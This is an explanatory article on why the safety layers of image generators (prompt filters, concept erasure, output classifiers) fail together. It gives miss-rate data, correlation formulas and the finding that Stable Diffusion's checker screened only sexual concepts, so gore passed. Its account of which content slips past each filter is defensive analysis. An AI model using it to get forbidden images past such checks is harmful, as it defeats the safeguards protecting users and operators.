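# Correlated failures across the safety layers of image generation pipelines

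## The four safety layers of an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The companies that run these generators forbid some kinds of pictures. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the material banned by the usage policies of seven platforms and technology firms into six groups: pornography, violence, disturbing images, illegal activity, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. Products enforce such rules with several safeguards in sequence, so that one might stop what another lets through. If the safeguards fail on the same requests, together they may protect little better than the best one alone.

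The text-to-image pipeline is the path from prompt to delivered image, and each safeguard on it is a layer. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a stabbing victim in a pool of blood, and the product bans gore. A prompt filter checks the words. If they pass, a text encoder converts them into numbers, and a generator draws a picture guided by those numbers. The developer may have altered either component so that the pipeline no longer produces gore. An output classifier checks the finished picture, and the user gets the image or a refusal.

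*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Jin, Weng and colleagues, describes the pipeline as three functions. The prompt checker maps a text to 0 or 1, the generator (which includes the text encoder) maps a text to an image, and the image checker maps an image to 0 or 1. The system delivers an image only when both checkers return 1. Neither checker takes both the text and the image as input.

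### The prompt filter

A prompt filter runs before the generator makes an image, so refusing a request at this stage takes little compute. However, the filter has to predict from the prompt alone whether the generator would produce something forbidden.

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, and the product refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. The second kind is a trained classifier, a small neural network that developers fit to prompts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". It gives each prompt a score, and the product refuses those above a threshold. Some classifiers instead measure how close the encoded prompt is to a stored set of forbidden concepts. The third kind is a general language model that checks whether the prompt breaks the rules. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the developer's written policy at the moment of use, so the developer can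 change the policy without retraining the model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*).

Jin and colleagues compared all three kinds of filter on 5,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 of them from an attack dataset, and 10,000 harmless ones. The word list caught 16% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. The best trained classifier at catching harm caught 83% but also flagged 15% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did about the same (84% and 14%), while the larger GPT-4o caught 91% but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, a language model built for moderation, flagged nothing at all, so the kind of filter alone is a poor guide to how well it works. Word lists aren't always weak, either. Zhang and colleagues compiled a long one for the categories of their own benchmark, and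 it beat every other single filter they tried on that benchmark.

A prompt filter classifies only the text of a prompt, so a change in wording can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English, then translated the rewrites back to check that the content was preserved. One open-source classifier flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 44% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more of the harmful prompts, catching 30% in standard English and about 5 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

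### The text encoder and the generator

An image generator cannot use words directly, so its text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, or one list for each word or piece of a word, that represents what the prompt means. In many systems the encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for texts and one for images, that both output lists of numbers of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and describes a training set of 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Training makes the two lists more similar when a text and an image belong together and less similar when they do not. This creates a shared numerical space in which a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photograph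 of a dog". Developers can use this space to steer a generator, and equally to filter prompts and pictures by measuring how close they are to the word "violence".

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. To train one, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have the network predict that noise. They repeat this with huge numbers of pictures and at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open model Stable Diffusion then generates an image. The program starts from pure random noise, the network predicts the noise, the program subtracts a portion of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean result remains. To save computation, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder network expands into pixels at the end.

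The generator uses the prompt at every step. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) explains how this works through cross-attention. For each region of the half-finished image, the model computes a weight for each piece of the prompt, and the region takes in information from each piece in proportion to its weight. A region that is turning into a face draws mostly on the words about the face. The same starting noise produces a different picture if the prompt's embedding is different.

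Newer generators often use a close relative, flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise towards an image. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, treat both families as the same loop. In the flow-matching case one step is

x′ = x + v(x, t, c) · (t′ − t)

where x is the current state of the image, c the encoded prompt, v the network's prediction, and t a clock that runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished image), with t′ the next tick.

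The encoder turns any text into an embedding, and the generator turns any embedding into a picture; neither labels its input safe or unsafe. The picture depends partly on the random starting point, so in the tests for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues generated two images for each prompt and counted the prompt as risky if either image was. Generators also differ greatly in what they draw from the same prompt. With no filters attached, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit pictures for 98% of the explicit prompts, and another open model, PixArt-α, did so for 21%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt-α's weights contain some restriction aimed at pornography, because the model was about as risky as the others in most other categories.

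### Concept erasure

Concept erasure is a restriction of that sort that developers deliberately add to a finished generator. The concept can be an object, an artist's style, a named person, or a whole category such as nudity or gore. Xie and colleagues group the methods by where they act: on the text encoder, so that the forbidden word no longer produces its usual embedding; on the cross-attention, so that the word no longer affects the picture; or on the denoising network itself.

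Zheng and colleagues state the goal precisely. From any half-finished image, the altered model given the forbidden prompt should take the same next step as the original model given some safe prompt. If this holds at every state the altered model passes through, a request for the stabbing victim produces an image of, say, a man lying unhurt on a pavement.

The user in that case gets a picture and no refusal. Erasure changes the output but sends no signal to the user or the next layer, so when it fails, the gore can be detected only by inspecting the image. A related family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove this steering and the filters, but an edit to the weights stays in place unless somebody retrains the model to bring the concept back.

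### The output classifier

The last layer is a classifier that checks the finished image. If it flags the image, the product usually shows a black rectangle or an error message. This layer can catch problems that no reading of the prompt would have predicted, such as a gory image produced by an innocent request. In the basic version of the pipeline, however, the classifier receives only the image, so it can't distinguish a realistic picture of a riot meant for a book cover from one meant as a forged news photograph.

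The basic output classifiers are small networks that work on CLIP's numerical description of the image, among them the safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion. Commercial moderation services offer proprietary ones. The newest kind is a multimodal language model, one that takes pictures as well as text, with instructions to say whether an image breaks the rules. Jin and colleagues tested examples of each on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless AI-generated images:

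| Output classifier | Kind | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | CLIP-based | 41% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector | CLIP-based | 54% | 4.2% |
| Azure Image Moderation | commercial service | 21% | 0.1% |
| LlavaGuard | multimodal language model | 45% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 86% | 2.9% |

The Azure service rarely flags harmless images but lets through nearly four in five harmful ones, a trade-off that may be deliberate. GPT-4o leads by a wide margin, but language models are slow as a last check. In this test, LlavaGuard took more than 12 seconds per image, while Q16 and the Multihead Detector took 0.2 seconds or less.

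### Products in which one model does several jobs

The four-part description fits older open systems best. In recent commercial products, a language model between the user and the generator may read, refuse, or rewrite the request. DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, 2023) already rewrote prompts automatically, so researchers who wanted to test it on their own wording had to ask it to leave the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in the multimodal model itself, which can therefore use everything it has learned about the world when it generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an added thinking mode that searches the web and reasons from a short request to a finished image.

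When a product rewrites prompts, a filter that checks only the user's original text does not check the text that guides the generator. One model can also perform more than one check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens the request, followed by a single multimodal monitor that examines both the generator's input and the image it produces. An output check of this design can take the prompt into account, but it also places one model, with any blind spots it has, at two points in the pipeline. Assessing the request, generating the image, and assessing the result remain separate functions.

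### Misses, false refusals and what counts as success

A miss is a layer's failure to stop a harmful request or image. A prompt filter misses when it lets a harmful prompt through, an output classifier misses when it lets a harmful image through, and concept erasure misses when the forbidden content still appears in the image. A layer that catches 54% of harmful images has a miss rate of 46%.

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the product turns down a request that breaks no rule. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, and counted a refusal whenever the user got no image or a completely masked one. One prompt asked for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft, and two of the four generators tested on it refused. The refusal rate depends heavily on what surrounds the generator. DALL·E 3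 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about private individuals when used through ChatGPT, but 7.5% when used through the programming interface. Across models and categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Any product can lower its miss rate by refusing more, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false refusal rate.

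Researchers use two measures for the pipeline as a whole. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that pass every filter, whether or not the resulting image is harmful. The attack success rate is the share that pass every filter and also produce an image that a human or machine judge finds harmful. Jin and colleagues ran several published attack methods, starting from 400 harmful prompts, against Stable Diffusion 1.5, with GPT-4o-mini filtering the prompts and the Multihead Detector filtering the images. With one method, 228 of the 400 attempts passed both filters, but only 33 of those produced a harmful image. With another, only 28 attempts passed, and all 28 images were harmful. The first method's bypass rate was about eight times the second's, but their attack success rates were nearly the same (8.25% and 7%).

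The gap exists because a harmful image reaches the user only if the prompt passes the filter, the generator draws the harmful content, and the image passes the classifier, all on the same request. Preventing any one of these is enough to keep the image of the stabbing victim off the user's screen.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates from a table like the one above gives the pipeline's overall miss rate only if a harmful input that gets past one layer is just as likely as any other to get past the next. In a working pipeline, the only harmful images that reach the classifier are those whose prompts passed the filter and whose content survived whatever erasure the developer applied. The classifier may catch its usual share of these images, or they may be the ones it is worst at detecting.

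## What it means for layers to fail independently

If the layers fail independently, the classifier catches its usual share of the images produced by harmful requests that the filter missed. The pipeline's miss rate is then the product of the layers' miss rates. For example, if the filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting images, the pipeline lets through 1% of harmful requests.

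The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their failure probabilities multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if their failures coincide perfectly. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish the two cases, because the individual failure rates are the same in both.

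### Two layers on the same requests

For two layers, one extra number closes the gap between the individual scores and the joint result. Let p₁ and p₂ be the layers' miss rates, and let φ be the correlation between their misses on the same requests. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows exactly from the definition of correlation, which is the joint rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the formula to analyse stacks of safeguards around language models, and *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) includes it in a design for layered controls on generative AI.

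If two layers each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% plus φ times 9%. That is 1% at φ = 0, 3.7% at φ = 0.3 and 6.4% at φ = 0.6. Correlation raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when the layers are better. If each layer misses only 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.01% under independence and 0.31% at φ = 0.3, about 31 times as high.

Correlated layers can still be worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. At φ = 0.6, adding a second layer that also misses 10% cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 6.4%, though a developer who assumed independence might have expected 1%.

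The joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because every request that both layers miss is among those that the better layer misses. This also limits φ. Even if the weaker layer misses everything that the better one misses, it must miss some further requests on its own, so the two records of misses cannot match perfectly. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the largest possible value is

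φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

In the comparison of output classifiers by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o missed 14% of harmful images and the Azure service missed 79%. With these miss rates, φ cannot exceed 0.21. A measured φ of 0.2 would therefore mean that Azure caught almost none of the images GPT-4o missed, whereas the same φ between two layers that each miss 10% of harmful images would mean fairly limited overlap.

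The formula applies only when both layers face the same requests. To measure φ between a prompt filter and an output classifier, researchers therefore have to stop the filter from blocking prompts, generate images even for the prompts it flags, and record the classifier's decision on every image. If they run the classifier only on what the filter passed, they learn the joint miss rate but not how the classifier would have performed on the rest, so they cannot calculate φ.

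These tests also need many requests. Among 400 harmful requests, two layers that each miss 10% would both miss an average of four if their failures were independent, and about 15 if the failures had a correlation of φ = 0.3. A test of that size can usually distinguish the two cases, but not at much lower failure rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. Safety-critical software often needs a far lower failure rate, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that at such low rates no experiment can justify the assumption of independence.

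### How many layers a stack is worth

Because the range of φ depends on the miss rates, it is awkward for comparing one pair of layers with another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, offers a different scale. It asks how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would let through as much as the real stack does. Yang calls the answer the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

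n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The effective number of independent layers is n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two independent layers with 10% miss rates give n = 2. If the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7% and n = ln(0.037) / ln(0.1), or about 1.4. At φ = 0.6, n is about 1.2, and with complete overlap it is exactly 1.

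Complete overlap gives n = 1 only when the miss rates are equal. Suppose one layer misses 10%, the other misses 40%, and the weaker layer also misses everything the better one misses. The geometric mean is 20%, the joint miss rate is 10%, and n is again about 1.4. The same value can therefore describe two equal layers with a modest correlation or a pair in which the weaker layer contributes nothing. To address this, Yang reports the lowest possible n for the given miss rates next to the measured one.

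The scale measures overlap rather than protection. At φ = 0.3, two layers that each miss 1% are worth about 1.3 independent layers, slightly less than a pair that each miss 10%, but the 1% pair lets through less than a tenth as much. If a test has no joint misses, the logarithm is undefined, so the test gives only a lower limit for n.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Layers can fail together without sharing a component or affecting each other, because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are easy to catch and 100 are hard, and that each of two layers misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 9 + 91 = 100 requests, or 10% overall.

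Suppose that within each group the layers fail independently. Both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of the easy requests, or about a tenth of one request, and 0.91 × 0.91 of the hard ones, or about 83. The joint miss rate is 8.3%, compared with the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give, and φ is 0.81. The failures are correlated because a miss by one layer is evidence that the request is hard, and the other layer is likely to miss a hard request too. For instance, an obscure extremist symbol might be missing from both a filter's word list and a classifier's training images, even if two companies with no contact built the layers.

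Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general case at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification and, for each input, the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which is the input's difficulty.

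If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so failures are independent on average only in that case. In the example above, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0729, which again gives 8.3%. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

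Correlated failures are a problem even when each program rarely fails. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the very hardest cause a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting a majority-vote system below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 under the assumed distribution.

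Image pipelines differ from this model in two ways. A single layer can block an image, so there is no majority vote. A developer also works with particular layers, while the model describes the average over randomly drawn programs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs even if the average pair does not. The theory gives a strong reason to expect correlation, but developers still have to measure it for any given pair.

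### The experiment with 27 programs

The standard test of independent failure is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

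The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

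One pair from their results shows that when failures are rare, φ can be small even though the effect is large. A Virginia program failed 2,297 times and an Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The φ for this pair is only 0.22.

The shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited numerical precision. More than one remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. This fits the difficulty model, although the experiment did not test it directly.

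Knight and Leveson limited their claims because they had studied only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The study was still controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they wrote that some proponents of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. The data did show a benefit from redundancy. According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems that took a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some did worse than some of the individual programs.

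The reason for a correlation hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know how much gets through, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to change. Replacing one of two similar classifiers may help if they share a blind spot, but it will do little if the missed images are hard for every available classifier. To separate these cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed fit a statistical model that gives each safeguard its own strength and each harmful behaviour its own difficulty, then check how much correlation remains. In their language-model stack, difficulty explained most of the correlation. Yang used a related method and found that the share explained by difficulty changed considerably with how difficulty was measured, so a leftover correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

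### A floor under the joint miss rate

In the example with 100 hard requests, each layer catches 9% of the hard ones, so adding layers keeps helping, though slowly. Adding layers doesn't help with some causes of failure. For example, if every layer enforces the same written policy and that policy omits a kind of image, no layer will stop images of that kind.

Eslamimehr gives a bound for such cases. Let γ be the share of harmful requests affected by the common cause, and suppose that the layers fail independently on all the others. In the worst case the common cause defeats every layer, and the joint miss rate is

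γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' miss rates on the other requests)

As the number of layers grows, the product shrinks towards zero and the total approaches γ. The table compares three stacks in which each layer, tested alone, misses 10%. In the last column, 2% of requests get past every layer and each layer misses about 8% of the rest.

| Number of layers | Independent layers | 10% of requests are hard | 2% of requests defeat every layer |
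|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

With two layers, the stack with the floor appears much safer than the one with hard requests, but adding more layers after the third barely improves it. A developer with a target of 1% could not reach it by improving how the individual layers handle everything else. They would have to find the 2% that all the layers miss and address its cause.

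### When failures offset each other

Failures can also be negatively correlated. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the difficulty model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty across inputs. The probability that both versions fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

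Suppose layer A misses 18% of one half of the requests and 2% of the other half, and layer B has the opposite pattern. Each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both layers miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of all requests. That is well under the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall, so on Yang's scale this pair counts as more than two layers.

This version of the model suits an image pipeline better than the original, since a text filter and an image classifier have less in common than two programs written to one specification. But when the layers are already good, complementary failures can offer only a small benefit over independent ones. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of cases jointly miss 1%, so perfectly complementary layers could remove only that 1%, and φ could go no lower than −0.11.

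The gain can be larger between the filter and the generator, because evasion and fidelity pull against each other. Wording vague enough to pass the filter may be too vague to make the generator draw the forbidden content. For a made-up illustration, let half the prompts be explicit and half vague:

| Wording | Passes the filter | Generator draws the harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10% | 90% | 9% |
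| Vague | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| All prompts | 35% | 50% | 7.5% |

Multiplying the overall rates, 35% and 50%, would predict 17.5%, more than twice the true figure. This trade-off may explain why one attack in Jin and colleagues' tests often passed both filters but seldom produced a harmful image, and joint pass rates from other image pipelines show it more directly. The protection holds for an average prompt, but an attacker can look for a better one. Wording that passes half the time and produces the harm half the time would succeed in 25% of attempts, and the averages in the table don't show whether such wording exists.

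### Three different questions about failing together

With an attacker who changes the request after each refusal, "do these layers fail together?" can mean three things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate them, and their distinction carries over to images as follows:

1. Can an attacker get the same kinds of harm past each layer? Testers attack the filter and the classifier separately, and record which kinds of harm got past each.
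2. Do both layers miss the same input? Testers send one set of requests to both layers and compare the misses. The formula for the joint miss rate applies here.
3. What gets through the whole product? Testers attack the assembled pipeline and count the harmful images that come out.

Testing two layers separately can make them look equally exposed even when each catches what the other misses. Suppose testers get gore past the prompt filter in one experiment and past the image classifier in another. The classifier may catch every picture produced by the prompts that fooled the filter, and the filter may block every prompt behind the pictures that fooled the classifier. No single request would then get gore past both layers.

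Testing can also understate the correlation between layers. If separate attacks on each layer succeed for almost every kind of harm, the results vary too little to show much correlation, but the layers might still miss many of the same ordinary requests.

Comparing the results of separate attacks also requires a baseline. Some harms are easier to obtain than others, so even two runs of one attack against an unprotected model will tend to succeed on the same harms. Alotaibi and Ahmed measure that agreement first, then check whether any pair of safeguards exceeds it.

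Comparing misses on a fixed set of requests avoids the first two problems but gives little information about a determined attacker, who can search for the rare requests that both layers miss. Searching against the whole pipeline can also be harder than the fixed-set results suggest, because one prompt has to get past every layer. The layers may also change each other's inputs. When a product rewrites prompts, the generator receives different text from what the filter approved, and concept erasure that only partly works might leave an image that a viewer still finds gory but a classifier no longer recognises. Results from attacking each layer separately can therefore overestimate or underestimate the pipeline's miss rate.

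These questions are easy to confuse. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, producing different inputs for each one, but described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

### False refusals accumulate

Each added layer can also block a harmless request by mistake, and one such mistake is enough to refuse it, whereas a harmful image gets out only if every layer misses it. If three independent layers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, about 86% of those requests pass all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the pipeline refuses the other 14%.

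Overlap between layers reduces the total rate of false refusals. If all three layers refuse the same harmless requests, the total stays at 5%, and if no two layers refuse the same one, it reaches 15%. If the layers fail independently, the total is 14%, which is already close to the worst case, so making their false refusals more diverse would raise it only slightly.

Even a short stack can block a noticeable share of legitimate requests. In an illustrative model of a company's AI assistant, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate that an input check and an output check together block 4.9% of them. Estimating a stack's false refusal rate from its separate layers can also give too low a figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a rate of 60% for their language-model stack from its individual members, but measured 83%.

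A developer can limit false refusals by making each layer less sensitive. For three independent layers to refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests in total, each could refuse only about 1.7%, and a layer that flags fewer harmless requests generally misses more harmful ones. Comparing a stack with its best single layer is therefore fair only if both refuse the same share of harmless requests.

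## Components and policies that layers share

Layers can fail together because some requests are hard for all of them, but also because they share a network, training data, a rulebook or a supplier. Anyone can look for such overlaps in an open system by reading its code and its model card, the short document that developers publish with a model.

### Stable Diffusion and its safety checker

The first versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, are the clearest example of layers sharing a component. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published Stable Diffusion, lists OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as the text encoder. CompVis also published the output classifier, called the safety checker, and its *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the same CLIP model as the parent model. The generator uses CLIP's text encoder, and the checker uses its image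 encoder.

The developers did not document how the checker decides. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the source code. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a list of numbers, and the program compares this list with 17 stored lists, one for each forbidden concept. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With I for the picture's list, cₖ for the list of concept k and tₖ for that concept's threshold, the checker replaces the picture with a black one if

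cos(I, cₖ) > tₖ for any k from 1 to 17

The checker stores one list of numbers for each concept it blocks. CLIP's text encoder, which also processes the user's prompt, produced each list from a word or phrase. The overlap is partial, because the generator uses the encoder's output for every piece of the prompt, while the checker compares its stored lists with the output of a separate image network.

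The release contained the 17 lists but not the concepts behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly, and all 17 were sexual. They later learned that LAION, which supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, had a plain-text list in one of its repositories, and the list confirmed their result. *DiffGuard* (2024) also describes all 17 as related to nudity.

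The checker would therefore pass the picture of the stabbing victim however much blood it contained. CompVis's card for Stable Diffusion lists "egregious violence and gore" as a misuse, but the only filter in the release did not screen for gore.

CLIP's associations also led the checker to block pictures that broke no rule. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The checker blocked the Trump pictures because CLIP placed them close to one of the stored concepts.

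Q16 and the Multihead Detector, the CLIP-based classifiers in Jin and colleagues' comparison, replace the stored concepts with a small trained network. This can help them recognise a wider range of harms, but both still depend on CLIP's embedding of the image.

CLIP can also be the basis of a prompt filter. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues pass the generator's text embedding through a small extra network and compare the result with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If this filter were combined with Stable Diffusion's own checker, the prompt filter, the generator and the output classifier would all depend on CLIP.

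### Generators with language-model encoders

Several open image generators released in 2025 and 2026 use a general language model as the text encoder. FLUX.2 [dev], which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, uses Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, according to the company's *FLUX.2* documentation. The Decoder describes the encoder as a vision-language model that interprets both text and images. The same model can also expand a short prompt into a more detailed one before encoding it, although users can choose a different model for that step.

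Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, for a widely used library for running image generators, explains that the prompt embedding comes from selected layers inside the language model, Mistral, so the generator does not use Mistral's written answers.

The FLUX.2 card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* reproduces, describes filters for explicit and copyright-infringing content at input and output, as well as fine-tuning that suppresses certain concepts in the generator. Black Forest Labs does not name the models behind these filters on the card, so it is unclear whether Mistral also does some of the filtering.

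*Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a compact research model from Microsoft that generates images from prompts encoded by Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. According to bigshanedogg, in *Mage-Flow (diffusers)*, an unofficial repackaging, Microsoft's code also uses the same copy of Qwen to check each prompt against a content policy and returns a placeholder image if the prompt is flagged. The same network is therefore both the prompt filter and the text encoder. The repackaged version keeps the encoder but leaves out the check, so it does no safety screening.

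Any change to a shared network affects both of its jobs. *Mage Flow NVFP4 AJH*, a compressed version that needs less memory, reports that all ten content-screening verdicts checked after compression were unchanged. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a result of ten unchanged verdicts is consistent with compression changing up to 26% of verdicts at the usual 95% confidence level. Mage-Flow illustrates the design but is not a large product. Microsoft released it for research only, and the original copy is no longer on Hugging Face, according to *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg's archived copy of the release.

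Other models go further and use one network both to interpret and to generate images. *Mage-Flow* lists Janus-Pro, Transfusion, BAGEL and Emu3.5 as examples. Janus-Pro shares only the main network between the two tasks and has separate visual encoders for them. If a developer used such a model to check its own images, the output classifier would also share components with the generator.

The table groups documented systems and filters by model family. Families with entries in more than one column are candidates for a common cause.

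| Model family | Text encoder or generator | Prompt filter | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1 | *Disciplined Diffusion* | Stable Diffusion safety checker, Q16, Multihead Detector |
| Mistral | FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral's safety classifier | – |
| Qwen | Mage-Flow | Mage-Flow's content check | – |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o image generation | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| BERT | – | NSFW-Text-Classifier, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa checkers | – |
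| Llama | – | Llama Guard 3 | – |

BERT is an older family of language models that developers often adapt into small classifiers. The entries in a row do not always belong to the same pipeline. For example, Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a filter around other generators, and Mistral's classifier is a separate product that a developer might not combine with FLUX.2.

### The same encoder

Suppose two output classifiers use the same image encoder, but their developers separately trained the parts that turn the encoder's output into a decision. If the encoder gives almost the same output for a picture of a bloody wound and a picture of spilled red paint, each classifier will tend to treat the two pictures alike, and so either pass the wound or block the paint. If both developers wanted to avoid false refusals, both classifiers will probably pass the wound.

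Sharing an encoder between the prompt filter and the generator has a more mixed effect, because the harm also depends on what the generator draws. If the encoder loses a word's meaning, the filter will miss the word, but the generator will have no information to draw it from. The risk comes from meanings that survive in the embedding and guide the picture but that the filter fails to detect. Zhang and colleagues added their extra network to catch such meanings, because CLIP was not trained to separate disguised harmful prompts from harmless ones, and plain distances in its space are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a prompt is harmful.

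The design also makes one safeguard depend on another's output, independently of the encoder. When the filter matches a prompt to a harmful concept, a later step uses that match to find and edit the harmful region of the image. If the filter misses a harmful prompt, the later step has no match to use, so both safeguards fail.

To test whether a shared encoder causes joint misses, a developer could train two versions of an output classifier on the same labelled pictures, one using CLIP embeddings and the other using embeddings from an unrelated network. The developer would set both versions to the same false refusal rate, run them and an existing CLIP-based classifier on the same harmful images, and compare which images each one misses. If the two versions miss about equally many images, but the CLIP version shares clearly more misses with the existing classifier, the encoder is the likely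 cause.

### The same training data

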